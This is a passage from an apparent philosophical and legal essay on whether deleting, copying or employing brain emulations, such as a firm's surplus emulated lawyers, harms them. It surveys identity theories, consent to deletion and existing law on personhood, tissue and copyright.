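| Replaceability without Singer's limit | No loss if an equally happy copy takes over the computer | A loss if nobody takes her place | A loss until the firm restarts the saved state | A loss, unless the firm creates somebody else |

The theories differ most on the two-hour copy. Deleting a year-old copy is a serious harm or wrong under four of the five theories, and under the fifth it is excusable only if somebody new gets to live in her place.

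### The forgotten party

In the 2017 talk *What would happen if we upload our brains to computers?*, Hanson asks his audience to imagine taking a drug at the start of a party that will stop them remembering it the next day. Late in the party, a guest might think he is about to die, because tomorrow's person won't remember any of it, or he might think he will live on and just not remember tonight. Hanson predicts that short-lived copies would take the second attitude, "not because it's philosophically correct, but because it helps them get along".

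So he offers the comparison as a forecast of how emulations would feel, and that forecast is plausible. But an employer might well use the comparison to justify deleting copies, and then it has to be accurate.

Comparing deletion to forgetting a party is accurate for the person who looks back. Hanson describes an emulated plumber who remembers working two hours a day for 20 years. Each day he made 1,000 copies, each copy did a two-hour job, and only one of them went on to the next day. Counting all the copies, he works more than 99 percent of the time, but he remembers a life of leisure. Like a guest who wakes up with no memory of the party, he has lost nothing that he could miss.

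The two cases differ in what each person can expect to experience. The guest falls asleep at midnight and wakes at eight. If somebody warns him at midnight that he will have a bad hangover, he has good reason to dread it, even though he won't remember how he got it. The lease-checker has no such reason to dread a headache that the other lawyer will have tomorrow. At eleven o'clock the other lawyer has already been awake on another machine all morning, and nobody will wake up having been the lease-checker.

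Hanson's comparison has a better defence than this suggests. Suppose that only memory and character connect us to our future selves. The guest's morning self remembers everything up to the moment the drug took effect and nothing after it. No later self therefore continues from his evening, just as none continues from the copy's two hours. If the copy dies, then the guest at midnight dies too, which nobody believes.

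This would be a strong reply if the drug erased every effect of the evening, but real amnesia doesn't do that. People who forget an event can keep a skill they picked up during it, or a dislike of somebody they met there, and the guest also keeps the same brain and the same bruised shin. Removing these differences would take a drug that restores his whole brain to its exact state at eight o'clock. It is much less obvious that he should be relaxed about taking that drug, and somebody who had fallen in love at the party might refuse it.

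Karnofsky's *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)* tells the story from the copy's side. A digital person with a deadline orders a temporary copy of herself without paying much attention to the details. She goes to sleep, wakes in a hotel room and learns from a video call with herself that she is the copy. Her other self assures her that she will go to bed tonight and carry on with her life tomorrow, minus one day's memories. She replies that this still "might be dying". The other self points out that ordinary sleep might also end one person and start another with the same memories.

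Ordinary sleep might also replace one person with another, but the new person would remember today. The reassurance about deletion is also somewhat suspicious because it comes from the other self, who will wake up tomorrow whichever of them is right.

On Karnofsky's own view, deleting a short-lived copy is less troubling. In *What counts as death?*, he describes himself as replaced by a new person at every moment. He cares about his future selves much as he cares about friends, and he minds death mostly because it would end his projects and relationships. The lease-checker's projects and relationships continue after she is deleted. But a lawyer who has spent a year on her own machine has formed some that would end with her, so even on this view she has something serious to lose.

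The length of the lost period also matters. Forgetting one evening is trivial, but someone who woke up to find a whole year gone would have suffered a grave injury. Even if the comparison with forgetting were sound, it would justify deleting a copy after a short task far better than it would justify deleting the 900.

### Does a second copy add anything?

Deleting one of 1,000 similar lawyers may seem less serious because the other 999 still have nearly everything that was valuable about her. Whether that is right depends partly on whether two identical minds have twice as much experience as one.

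In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) considers two brains in exactly the same conscious state. Duplication is his name for the view that there are two experiences that feel the same, and Unification is the rival view that there is only one experience, with two physical bases. If Unification were true, copying a brain in agony would add no pain to the world, and nobody would have a moral reason not to do it.

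Bostrom also points out that the universe may be infinite. Every possible state of a human brain would then occur somewhere, whatever we did, so under Unification none of us could cause pain. If your brain reached a state that existed nowhere else at 10:32 tonight, it might start producing experience then and stop two minutes later. The cosmology is uncertain, but the case of the copied brain in agony doesn't rely on it and is by itself a good reason to prefer Duplication.

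Bostrom then asks when one mind becomes two. He imagines a computer made of copper wire that runs a conscious program, and splits every wire lengthwise. An imaginary line down the middle of each wire changes nothing, because current blocked in one half would flow through the other. Once insulation separates the halves, each could go on computing by itself, so there are two minds, and moving them apart afterwards makes no difference. A data centre that doubled each small component for reliability, and rejoined the signals after every step, would therefore still be running one lawyer, while two complete machines in lockstep would be running two.

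Bostrom suggests that a computer with leaky insulation or unreliable parts could produce a fraction of a mind, such as 0.85. Its experiences would feel no fainter than usual, but there would be less experience in total, just as there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two do.

Suppose the firm has been running a lawyer on two machines in lockstep and switches one off. If Duplication is true, this ends a stream of experience. Yet few people would call it a killing, since the other copy goes on to have every thought the first would have had.

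Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, isolates this intuition. Alice is 21 and terminally ill, but her brain is intact, and there is just time to scan it. The same is true of Bob and many others. We can give N lives, each as good as the rest, and we have four options:

- run Alice's life N times at once, on different computers;
- run Alice's life N times in a row;
- run N different people's lives at once;
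- run N different people's lives in a row.

Nobody outside will ever observe these lives or be affected by them, and nothing else outside will be affected either. Kent also stipulates that every run of Alice's life uses the same virtual surroundings and the same list of random numbers, so all the runs match exactly. Alice never remembers another run or suspects that there are any.

Kent finds no good reason to prefer running the lives simultaneously or one after another, as long as all of them will certainly finish. Choosing between Alice and a variety of people is harder. If each life has value V and values add up, N runs of Alice are worth N × V, the same as the lives of N different people. On that assumption, we should scan Alice and leave everybody else to die, because scanning one brain costs less than scanning N.

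Most people will recoil from that. Kent distinguishes two explanations. According to replication futility, the repeats add nothing, so a thousand runs of Alice's life are worth V. According to replication inferiority, the repeats are worth something, but less than new lives. If each run were worth 90 percent of the one before, to use an invented figure, a thousand runs would be worth about 10 V, compared with 1,000 V for a thousand different people.

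The usual reason for diminishing value doesn't apply here. We tire of oranges by the eleventh, but Alice can't tire of lives she doesn't remember, and nobody else is watching. Kent still has the intuition that repeats are worth less. He says he would be glad of an extra year of emulated life, but that his gratitude for a promise to repeat the same year on other machines would be "at best muted". Fairness also explains why we should save Bob, since Alice would otherwise receive N lives and he would receive none, but it doesn't imply that Alice's repeats are worthless.

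Parfit seems to have leaned towards futility. He considered whether someone who divides in two should be pleased that the two lives together last twice as long as one. Kent points out that Parfit still judged division only about as good as ordinary survival and never explained why the extra years counted for so little.

If exact repeats add nothing, nearly exact ones can't add much. Kent imagines Alice living two lives that are identical except that, once or twice in each, a single point in her vision is briefly a slightly different shade. It would be odd if that made the second life worth as much as the first. We therefore need a measure of how different two lives are, but nobody has one. Kent warns against using any such measure to discount living humans who seem alike, and suggests treating the distance between any two living humans as infinite for practical purposes.

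The futility argument supports the firm's case much less than it appears to. The lawyers are alike because they share a past, but each would lose a different future if deleted. Each has her own clients and colleagues, so her next 40 years would be nothing like a sibling's. Even the lease-checker, who differs from her maker by only two hours of experience, would live a quite different life if the firm let her. The argument is stronger for copies that barely diverge, such as a thousand who each check the same standard clause for an hour.

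It is also odd to apply futility only to good lives. The lives Kent considers are all worth living, and it is tolerable to say that the thousandth repeat of a happy life adds nothing, but it would be monstrous to say the same of a life of torture. Anyone who accepts futility for happiness but not for pain needs a reason for the difference.

Deleting one of 1,000 copies of a lawyer may take everything from that copy, even if the rest of the world loses very little. Identical twins share their genes and often much of their upbringing, but no court treats killing one as less serious because the other is alive.

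### The restored parachutist

Restarting an emulation from a saved state could partly undo its death. Hanson wrote in 1994 that backups would bring near immortality to those who could afford them. Schwitzgebel's *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (2026) describes the case of Shriya, a conscious AI with a humanlike mind and a robot body, who pays for a backup once a year. She dies in a parachuting accident in August. A week later a new Shriya arrives, restored from her March backup and feeling as if she had just fallen asleep and woken up. Her housemate Alaleh tells her what she has missed, and she has to retake her knitting course.

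Schwitzgebel compares this to a video game in which the player loses some progress and returns to the last save point. He then considers older backups. If Shriya is 35 and hasn't been able to afford a backup for ten years, the restored person is 25. If her only backup is from when she was five, the restored child would probably grow up to be a very different person, and Shriya's friends would have lost nearly as much as in an ordinary death. Measured crudely by time, the restored person lacks about 1 percent of Shriya's life in the original story, 29 percent in the ten-year version and 86 percent in the last. No point on that scale looks like the boundary between losing memories and dying, so Schwitzgebel suggests that death would become a matter of degree.

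He leaves the practical consequences open. If someone kills the restored Shriya, does it matter whether her latest backup is ten days or ten years old? If she becomes deeply depressed and ends her life so that an earlier, happier version can take over, is that suicide? Firefighters who can save either a human couple or Shriya and Alaleh, whose backups are seven months old, should probably save the humans. But if rescuers always chose the humans, being impossible to restore would become a kind of privilege, and AI persons would never quite have equal rights.

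Schwitzgebel's view works well for Alaleh, who gets most of her friend back. It is less clear that it works for the Shriya who fell. Her last five months are a branch with no continuation, like the lease-checker's two hours. If the restored Shriya is a different person, the one who fell has died. Someone who thinks identity can branch would say she survives with a gap. People who hold either position could agree with Schwitzgebel about how much of Shriya's life and character the world has lost.

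Shriya's case also differs from a surplus lawyer's in an important way, because the restored Shriya exists only as a result of the earlier one's death. Her restoration replaced the life lost in the accident, except for five months. When the firm deletes a lawyer whose siblings are still running, no life is restored, because the siblings would have been running anyway. An old saved state that nobody ever loads doesn't change this, because a death is partial only if somebody restarts the one who died.

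### Erasing a saved state that nobody is using

A saved state has no experiences, so erasing one causes no pain and interrupts no thought. Schwitzgebel imagines a villain who secretly deletes the backup of a person called Shriya, who never needs it and never finds out. He thinks the villain has still wronged her by putting her at risk, and he asks whether the wrong is more like assault or reckless endangerment. Endangerment seems closer. Someone who removes a parachutist's reserve parachute has wronged the parachutist even if the main one opens, and the wrong is greater the more likely the parachutist was to need the reserve.

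How bad it would be to erase the firm's old saved state therefore depends on what else exists. If the running lawyers have no other backup, the file ensures that any of them who is lost can be restored with only one year missing instead of losing all 41. If the firm also makes nightly backups, the old file adds almost no protection. Once the firm has deleted every running lawyer and every later backup, the file is all that remains of her, and erasing it means that nobody will ever again remember her childhood as their own.

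On Marquis's theory, killing is wrong because it deprives the victim of a future like ours. The theory works badly for deleting a stored file. The file could have one such future, a thousand or none, depending on how many times somebody loads it, so nobody can say how many victims there would be.

The cooled surgical patients Hayworth describes are a better guide. They aren't experiencing anything either, but ending the life of one on the operating table would plainly be killing. A paused lawyer is in the same position, so erasing her latest state would be as bad as deleting her while she was running. As long as any of the copies is running, erasing the state from last March is more like destroying a spare than killing the patient, because the woman it records went on to live another year in many copies.

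### The 900

The firm can't call its plan a set of partial deaths. The earlier figure of 1/50 for the badness of deletion depends on somebody waking up afterwards with a year missing, and under this plan nobody would. To turn 900 deaths into 900 losses of a year, the firm would have to start 900 fresh copies from the old saved state, and those copies would need the same computers that it wants to free.

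The firm can avoid the loss of experience by storing an archive copy of each lawyer just before stopping her. It would then be pausing her instead of deleting her. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates that emulations could afford to store an archive copy at least every five minutes of their own time.

Deleting the 900 lawyers outright would, according to most of the theories, be much closer to killing them than to giving them amnesia. Someone who gives much weight to the desire view might discount the harm, because the 100 remaining lawyers will pursue whatever plans all of them shared a year ago. Even with a discount of half, and a 20 percent chance that the lawyers have moral status, the expected harm would equal 90 deaths.

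If the firm had changed its mind one minute after starting the copies, the 900 would have had no clients, friends or cases of their own, and almost exactly the same desires as the 100 it kept. On the desire view, stopping them then would have done little harm. On the deprivation view, it would have done slightly more harm than stopping them now, because each would have lost an extra year of life.

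## How to judge consent to being copied, put to work and deleted

The firm's best defence for deleting 900 lawyers may be that they agreed to it. Suppose the contract lawyer signed an agreement just before the firm saved her state, while she was still a single emulation. The agreement lets the firm make as many copies of her as it likes, put them to legal work, and delete any it no longer needs. All 1,000 copies remember signing, but none has signed anything since, and some of the 900 now want to carry on. The lawyer risked nothing on the day she signed, and the consequences fall on her copies a year later.

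### The scan

Before the laboratory scanned the woman's brain, she had to agree to a procedure that would destroy it and might be her own death. An adult can reasonably take that risk if she understands it. But she was also deciding for somebody who would wake up afterwards, and she couldn't know who would hold the file in 20 years or what they would want from it. A tissue donor can sign a form that permits almost any future research, because frozen cells can't suffer. A brain scan needs narrower permission, and whoever runs it should ask the first emulation, as soon as it can answer, whether it wants to continue.

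Consent is even weaker for Emma, the emulation made from the combined scans of thousands of volunteers. The volunteers agreed to be scanned, but none of them is Emma, so they permitted only the use of their data. Bradley and Saad point out that Emma can't consent to the training that forms her mind, because it starts before she can consent to anything. That training also shapes any answer she gives later. The lawyer is better placed, because 40 years of ordinary life had formed her opinions before the firm asked her.

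### Signing for a copy

O is again the lawyer at the moment the firm saved her state. She knew more about her copies than any parent knows about a child, because they would share her tastes, her fears and her patience for work on leases. But she knew much less about their prospects. If she put the chance of a slump this deep at one in ten, then by her estimate each copy had a 9 percent chance of being deleted within the year. Few people would accept that risk for an office job, and O may never have calculated it.

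An original who expects to carry on unharmed has little reason to bargain hard for her copies. In the discussion attached to *Superintelligence 18*, one participant notes that an employer could easily find people who would agree to be copied with almost no assurances about what happened next. Egoists who don't think of a copy as themselves would agree, and plenty of them probably exist already. Employers would therefore get consent most easily from the people who care least about their copies. Another participant suggests that a copy enslaved by its fellow copies has only itself to blame, because it must be the sort of person who seizes control when it can. This is unfair to the enslaved copy, because all the copies share that character but only some suffer for it.

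Whether O's signature binds a copy depends on what we compare the signature with. Someone who promises to teach next term has to do it even if she no longer wants to, because she made the promise. On Lewis's view of identity, each copy is in the same position, because all 1,000 lawyers already existed when O signed, sharing one body.

A parent can also agree to an operation for a small child, but parents are supposed to decide for the child's benefit, and they lose the authority as the child becomes able to decide. A copy wakes up as a competent adult, so O's authority over her would last only until someone could ask her to decide for herself.

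If the copy is a different person from O, O's agreement doesn't bind the copy, because two people can't make a contract that obliges a third to work for one of them, let alone to die.

Parfit's view falls between these, and one of his examples in *Reasons and Persons* fits it well. A young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will inherit large estates in several years. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants. Only his wife can revoke it, and he makes her promise not to, even if he later asks her to. He regards his ideals as essential to him, so he thinks an older man who asked for the land back would no longer quite be himself. O could similarly have asked the firm to ignore any copy who changed her mind. But while the wife might be right to keep her promise about the land, she would not be right to let somebody kill her husband because the young man had asked her to.

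| View of identity | Closest comparison | Effect of O's agreement on a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Lewis, Cerullo | A promise about one's own future | Binds her as far as any such promise can |
| Parfit, Hayworth | A promise by a very similar earlier self | Has some hold on her, which weakens as she changes |
| Psychological continuity without branching; Olson's view, extended to hardware | A contract binding a stranger, or briefly a parent's decision | Doesn't bind her once she can answer for herself |

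The choice of view matters more for lesser duties than for deletion. It could settle whether a copy must keep the secrets of clients she met before the copying. But even on Lewis's view, nobody should enforce a promise to die. If a man signed an agreement to give a surgeon his heart in a year, in return for money for his family, and then refused on the day, the agreement wouldn't entitle the surgeon to take it.

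### The claim that she would not otherwise exist

The firm could reply that a surplus lawyer has nothing to complain about, because it would not have made her if O had not accepted the deletion clause, and she was glad to have her year of life.

This is a version of the non-identity problem, which Parfit made famous. *The Nonidentity Problem* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that almost any change in how or when a couple conceives would lead to a different child. Somebody whose parents had her in bad circumstances therefore can't easily say that they should have waited, because then she would never have been born.

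In *The Paradox of Future Individuals* (1982), Kavka tested the argument with a couple who have no plans for children but have one to sell into slavery. The slave's life is hard but still worth living, so the child is no worse off than if it had never existed. Kavka, like nearly everyone, thought the couple had plainly done wrong. He concluded that we may not treat a person's creation merely as a means to our ends, even if the person gains from it.

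In *Against Willing Servitude*, Bales (2024) argues that an act can be wrong even if it leaves nobody worse off. If a husband changes his wife's restaurant order while she is out of the room because he thinks she should eat something healthier, he can wrong her even if she enjoys the meal just as much, because the decision was hers to make. Bales also draws on the philosopher Smolkin's view that we wrong someone by creating her with a life that lacks one of the central goods people need to flourish. Autonomy is one of these goods, and a child created to be a slave will never have it.

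The lawyer has a simpler answer, which the slave child may not have. The firm could have loaded the same file onto the same computer at the same minute, under a contract that let surplus copies choose a pause. The same lawyer would have woken up, so she is worse off than she would have been under better terms, and the puzzle about identity hardly arises. Wolf (2009) argues in *Do Future Persons Presently Have Alternate Possible Identities?* that even for humans the usual reasoning relies on too narrow a conception of identity, and that the same child could have been born in other circumstances. That claim is debatable for children, but it is much easier to accept for a worker loaded from a file.

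The firm may argue that it would never have made the lawyer if it couldn't delete her later. Schwitzgebel and Garza answer this with the case of Ana and Vijay, who have a child, give him eight happy years, and then kill him painlessly so that they can afford a boat. They wouldn't have had him if they had thought they would be paying until he was 18. He still doesn't owe them his life, because deciding to have a child brings a responsibility that the parents can't later drop. The same holds for the firm. The fact that the lawyer would otherwise not have existed can at most excuse making her. Deleting her is a separate act, and it can make her worse off because she now exists.

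### The work, and the freedom to leave it

An employer can ask a copy directly about the work on her first morning, and she will know exactly what the job is like, but she may have nowhere else to go.

In a June 2016 review of *The Age of Em* for Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan asked why employers wouldn't copy the most "robot-like" people they could find, humble workaholics with little private life who would serve without complaint. He also asked why employers wouldn't use threats of pain or death to get more work out of them.

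Hanson replied that he had never ruled out slavery, and had only said there was no good reason to expect most emulations to be slaves. Research on motivation suggests that threats of pain help only with the most routine physical labour, and they aren't what drives the few hundred most productive people alive. In a second Econlib post, Caplan objected that this research covers workers who are free to quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists were not free to quit, and they built a bomb quickly while fearing execution. Caplan accepts that terror often backfires when an owner can't tell what a slave is capable of. An owner who threatened to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output, for example, would have to kill 90 percent of the workforce. But the owner of many copies of one person would know well what each could do, and could set quotas to match.

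One weapons programme is weak evidence, particularly since many of its scientists also had patriotic motives and generous rewards. Caplan's argument about quitting is stronger. A worker who can quit will leave an employer who tortures her, so the right to quit protects her far more than any finding about productivity does.

The two also disagreed about docility. After reading up on the economics of slavery, Hanson wrote in *Caplan Debate Status* that he still saw no rationale for all emulations being slaves, and even less for their being too docile to have human personalities. Caplan argued in *Robin's Turing Test* that docile slaves cost less because their owner doesn't have to spend anything on frightening them. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson treats docility as a side issue for most of the book's forecasts, but it is central to judging consent. If employers choose people who agree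 to whatever they are asked, those people's agreement is poor evidence that the terms are fair.

Even if she weren't enslaved, a copy earning Hanson's subsistence wages would soon be unable to pay for her hardware if she resigned. We normally accept that people who take jobs because the rent is due have consented. But a copy who resigns might lose her life as well as her income. Higher pay wouldn't entirely solve this. Bradley and Saad argue that even the market rate isn't fair compensation for a worker who has had no adequate chance to look for other work and can't easily access the money. An employer could do more for a copy's freedom by letting her take her latest state to a competitor.

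### Workers who want to serve

According to *Superintelligence 18*, Bostrom thinks artificial minds might live much like slaves even if nobody owned them, and that employers might select ones that like living this way. If an employer did this well, the workers would be delighted to serve.

Petersen, in *Designing People to Serve* (2011), argues that it could be permissible to create people who want to serve us. He imagines a machine, the Person-o-Matic, that builds a person with any desires its user chooses. One button makes somebody who loves folding laundry as much as we love food. He argues that we never consented to the appetites we evolved, yet we don't think they make us unfree. The laundry lover serves our ends while pursuing its own, so we are not *merely* using it. It also can't complain that its makers should have given it a taste for sculpture, because the sculptor would have been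 somebody else. Petersen admits that he sometimes can't shake the feeling that there is "something ethically fishy here".

Petersen also thinks that if the laundry lover reasoned its way out of its passion, it would be wrong to make it carry on. If the laundry ran out, he thinks we would have to help by supplying deliberately dirtied clothes. So even on his view, an employer who creates workers to love a job has duties to them when the job disappears.

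In their 2020 paper, Schwitzgebel and Garza object that such servants may lack self-respect. Their example is a talking cow from a Douglas Adams novel that recommends its own rump to diners and looks forward to becoming their steaks. The cow has a mind as good as the diners' but values its life less than their dinner, and Schwitzgebel and Garza blame its makers for this. They would require anyone who creates a being of human standing to give it a proper sense of its own worth, and enough time and experience to question the values it started with.

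Schwitzgebel and Garza illustrate the second requirement with two space probes. Sun Probe is manufactured already longing to dive into the Sun and send back data as it burns. Second Probe has robot parents, goes to school, tries out other ideas, and gradually becomes a solar scientist who wants to make the same dive. By the end the two differ only in their memories. Schwitzgebel and Garza think Second Probe chooses more freely, because it has had the chance to want something else.

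Bales puts the objection in terms of autonomy, or governing oneself. A pure servant wants to clean the room only because a human wants a clean room, so its desires depend entirely on the human's. He compares it to Thomas Hill's example of a deferential wife, who wears what her husband likes and invites the guests he prefers. The history of a desire matters too. In a case from the philosopher Alfred Mele, Ann is a hard-working graduate student and Beth is an easy-going one, until the dean has Beth hypnotised into a psychological twin of Ann. Both then want the same things for the same reasons, but only Ann governs herself.

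Petersen can object that if a being designed to love its work were an exact duplicate of one that evolved, it seems odd that one should be free and the other not. Bales replies that only an agent can disrespect somebody's will, and evolution isn't an agent. That won't persuade someone who thinks autonomy depends only on how a mind works now, and Bales acknowledges that he assumes that view is false.

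These authors write mainly about minds that somebody designs. An emulated worker starts with a human character, so it matters whether her employer selected her or altered her. If the firm interviewed 500 lawyers and scanned the one who minded deletion least, it altered nobody's will. Her attitude developed over decades, as Second Probe's did, and she has plenty of desires unconnected with the firm. If the firm instead took a lawyer who dreaded deletion and edited her until she welcomed it, it would be doing to her what the dean did to Beth. Shulman's training trials are closer to editing than they first appear, because an employer who kept the most compliant copies in each round would have deliberately shaped the survivors' attitudes, even if no single round changed anyone much.

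### The ending

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill thought the law was right not to enforce a contract in which a man willingly sells himself into slavery. Mill generally opposed interfering with choices that mainly affect the chooser, out of respect for the chooser's liberty. But he wrote that the principle of freedom "cannot require that he should be free not to be free", because the man would be using his liberty once to give up all further use of it.

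An irrevocable agreement to be deleted has the same fault. So would Hanson's proposed contracts, under which a copy would end once it could no longer pay its way, if the copy couldn't back out. A society can still let people choose death without letting anyone hold them to that choice. Several countries permit assisted dying, and patients there can change their minds. Canada lets some patients who expect to lose the capacity to consent give it in advance, but a patient who then refuses or resists, even by gesture, cancels the arrangement.

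The same reasoning applies to the lease-checker's decision to end at eleven. If she still thinks it sensible when the time comes, and could refuse, her consent is about as good as anyone's. If she has changed her mind, the decision she remembers making gives the firm no right to delete her.

Copies with only two hours of separate experience would mostly answer alike, so a firm that chose the right lawyer to copy might hear very few refusals. But on the hourly schedule it would ask for consent about 350,000 times a year. If one copy in 1,000 refused, there would be about 350 people a year whom the firm couldn't delete. The firm could reasonably predict the next copy's answer from the last thousand, but it would still have to ask her.

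### A test, and the agreement of a year ago

A copy's consent to deletion is valid if it meets four conditions at the time when the firm is about to stop her:

1. **Information.** She knows what the firm will erase, what saved states will remain, and how likely anyone is to start them.
2. **A real alternative.** She can refuse without facing something about as bad, such as a pause that nobody ever intends to end.
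3. **A right to withdraw.** She can change her mind until the last moment.
4. **No tampering.** Nobody has altered her desires to get a yes, or engineered the conditions in which she gives it.

The fourth condition is harder to meet for an emulation than for a human. The firm could start 50 fresh copies, try a different way of asking on each, and use the most successful one on everybody else. It could also save a lawyer's state when she was at her most obliging and start every copy from it, much as Emma's owners chose the mood in which she started office work. Bradley and Saad note that we demand stronger evidence of consent from somebody giving a kidney to a stranger than from a patient having routine treatment, because the donor gets no medical benefit. Deletion likewise benefits the firm and not the lawyer, so somebody independent should ask for her consent, and ask again some days later.

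The agreement O signed a year ago meets part of this standard. She understood the clause, though perhaps not the odds. She could have refused and kept her job. As far as anyone knows, the firm hadn't altered her. But the firm is treating her signature as final, and the 900 have had no chance to withdraw. Her agreement is rather weak evidence of what they might say now, since each has lived through a year that O knew nothing about when she signed.

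The firm therefore has to ask each of them. Some may accept deletion, and the firm can rely on their answer if its offer of a pause is genuine. The old agreement still has some force against those who refuse. They can't say that the firm promised them permanent work, and it may have bought computers because it relied on the clause. Mill thought that people who encourage others to rely on them acquire obligations. Such an obligation could require a lawyer to give up her computer and accept a pause she would rather avoid, but not to let the firm erase her.

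## Who would own a copy under existing law

No jurisdiction has ruled on the legal status of an emulated human. If some of the 900 lawyers refused deletion and somebody took their case to court, the judge would have to reason from rules about people, companies, animals, body parts and software. Most of those rules favour the firm, but its rights over the lawyers have more gaps than a manager might expect.

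### Persons and things

Lawyers in Western countries usually divide everything into persons, who can hold rights and duties, and things, which persons can own. Every human is a person from birth, and companies are persons too. Kurki (2023) argues in *Legal Personhood* that this division is too crude. Slaves in the American South were property, yet courts tried them for crimes, and they could appeal if convicted. A medieval English outlaw had lost his rights, but nobody could own him.

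Kurki treats legal personhood as a bundle of separate rights and duties. An infant has the passive ones. The law protects her life, liberty and body, she can own property, nobody can own her, and a representative can sue in her name. An adult also has the active ones, such as making her own contracts and answering for her crimes. A being with most of the bundle is clearly a person, but a legislature can grant some of it without the rest. It could forbid firms to torture emulated workers, for example, while letting firms own them.

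An emulated lawyer would probably start with no legal rights. She would have less protection than a cat, which is also property but is covered by animal cruelty laws.

In *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) distinguish legal persons such as companies, which legislatures create and can abolish, from human beings, whom the law recognises as persons because of what they already are. A statute that gave the lawyer the status of a company would therefore let her own property and sue, but it wouldn't give her a right to life, because dissolving a company doesn't kill anyone. They also find that the law treats AI systems as objects everywhere it has ruled on them.

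In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026) describes two kinds of reason lawmakers might have for making a machine a legal person. It might be convenient, as it was with companies, or the machine might matter for its own sake. He thinks neither reason is good enough yet for AI. An emulated lawyer has a better claim on the second ground than a chatbot, because her mind is organised like a human brain.

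### The brain and the scan

The laboratory started with a piece of tissue, and the best-known American case on tissue is *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990). Doctors at UCLA removed John Moore's spleen in 1976 to treat his leukaemia. One of them, David Golde, used the cells to develop a cell line, which the university patented. Moore only learned of this years later. The California Supreme Court held that he didn't own the cells once they had left his body, so he couldn't claim the profits as their owner, but he could sue Golde for hiding his research and financial interests before the operation.

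By this reasoning, the scanned woman's family couldn't claim the emulation just because it came from her brain. They might have a case if the laboratory had concealed its plans when she agreed to the scan. The majority in *Moore* worried about burdening researchers with property claims over cells, which have no interests of their own. Justice Mosk, dissenting, compared profiting from another person's body to slavery. The comparison seems strained for a spleen, but much less so for an emulation that is awake and working.

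English courts hold that nobody owns a corpse, but that body parts can be owned once somebody has preserved or dissected them with enough skill. In 1996 the Court of Appeal held that a hospital had not turned a dead woman's brain into property merely by fixing it in paraffin. Two years later the court upheld the conviction of an artist who had stolen anatomical specimens from the Royal College of Surgeons. A laboratory that had sliced a whole brain for scanning would have a strong claim to own the slices.

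Data protection law adds little. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people see the data that organisations hold about them and, in some cases, have it erased, but it doesn't cover the dead. Member states can make their own rules for dead people's data, and Denmark protects it for ten years after death. Present methods map a brain only after death, so most of the scan would be created after the person had lost these rights.

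Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024. Both define it as information from measuring the *activity* of the nervous system. Recordings from the living woman's brain would qualify, but a wiring map made from slices of her dead brain probably wouldn't, even though it holds far more of what makes her who she is. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American company, to delete data it had collected from a former senator through a headset.

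If the woman had survived her scan, an order like that would let her have the lawyers deleted by exercising her right to erase her own data. Privacy law assumes that data about a person can't have interests that conflict with hers.

### The saved state and the machines

Engineers wrote the program that runs the lawyers, so the copyright belongs to them or their employer, and the firm presumably has a licence. The saved state, a long list of numbers, is harder to classify. In 1991 the US Supreme Court held that a telephone company had no copyright in its alphabetical listings, because copyright protects originality, not the work of collecting information. Anything a laboratory added to a brain scan would be an error, so a good scan contains as little originality as possible.

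So the firm may own every disk that the lawyers are stored on without holding copyright in any of their minds. It could rely on trade secret law, which protects valuable information that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. In Europe it might also have a database right, which rewards investment in gathering data. These protections mostly stop other people from using the file, and they don't establish that a conscious being can be property.

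Whoever owns the processors a copy runs on may switch them off, unless they have promised a customer to keep them running. A human tenant who falls behind on rent generally gets notice and a court hearing before a landlord can evict her. A copy who can't pay for her computer would get neither, because the law would treat her as software belonging to the computer's owner or the customer.

### The contracts she drafts

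The leading American authority on machine authorship is the D.C. Circuit's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register the copyright in a picture and named his "Creativity Machine" as its only author. The Copyright Office refused, and the court agreed that an author must be human. It relied on provisions of the Copyright Act that assume authors can own property, sign documents, form intentions and have a nationality or a home. It also noted that copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, that a surviving spouse or children can inherit certain rights, and that the Act treats machines as tools.

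An emulated lawyer fits this description much better than the Creativity Machine. She can sign a document electronically, and she remembers being a citizen. The court wrote that machines "lack minds and do not intend anything", which would be hard to maintain about someone who can explain why she moved a clause. She fits less well on lifespan, since she might run for centuries. Whether she can own property depends on whether she is a person, so that feature can't help decide the matter. The court added that no single feature was essential, since nineteenth-century wives could be authors even though they couldn't own their copyrights.

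Still, the court held that an author must be human, and an emulation might not count as human. The Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026 (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). The justices remain free to consider human authorship in a later case (Morgan Lewis, *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted*, 2026).

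The firm does reasonably well whether the lawyer is a human employee or a machine. If she is human, her contracts are works made for hire, and the firm counts as their author. If she is a machine, the firm can't rely on that rule. Reed Smith's *DC Circuit Affirms AI Cannot Be Author Under Copyright Act* notes that the Copyright Office also rejected Thaler's argument that the picture was made for hire. But the firm could name as the author a human who used her as a tool. Wolters Kluwer's commentary *Thaler v. Perlmutter* expects the human-author rule to have little practical effect for this reason. The Copyright Office wants evidence of real creative input, though, and a manager who only forwarded the client's email probably hasn't contributed any. Without that input, the drafts would have no copyright. The firm might not mind much, because clients pay for a contract that works and seldom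 for the exclusive right to copy it.

The licence to practise law would cause more trouble, because it belonged to the scanned woman, who is dead. Until a bar admitted emulations, the firm would have to treat the drafts of all 1,000 emulated lawyers as software output and have a licensed human take responsibility for them.

### Servitude by contract

In *Law, Artificial Intelligence, And Science Fiction* (JURIST, 2021), the legal scholars João Marinotti and Asaf Lubin argue that ordinary copyright and contract law could turn uploaded people into servants without anybody intending it. Their example is *Upload*, a television comedy in which companies scan the dying and run them in a virtual resort. The hero, Nathan, accepts the terms of service on a hospital trolley. After the scan he can't work, own anything or make a contract. His girlfriend pays his bills and controls what he wears and eats,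 and if she stops paying, the company can delete him. The company also owns whatever the uploads create.

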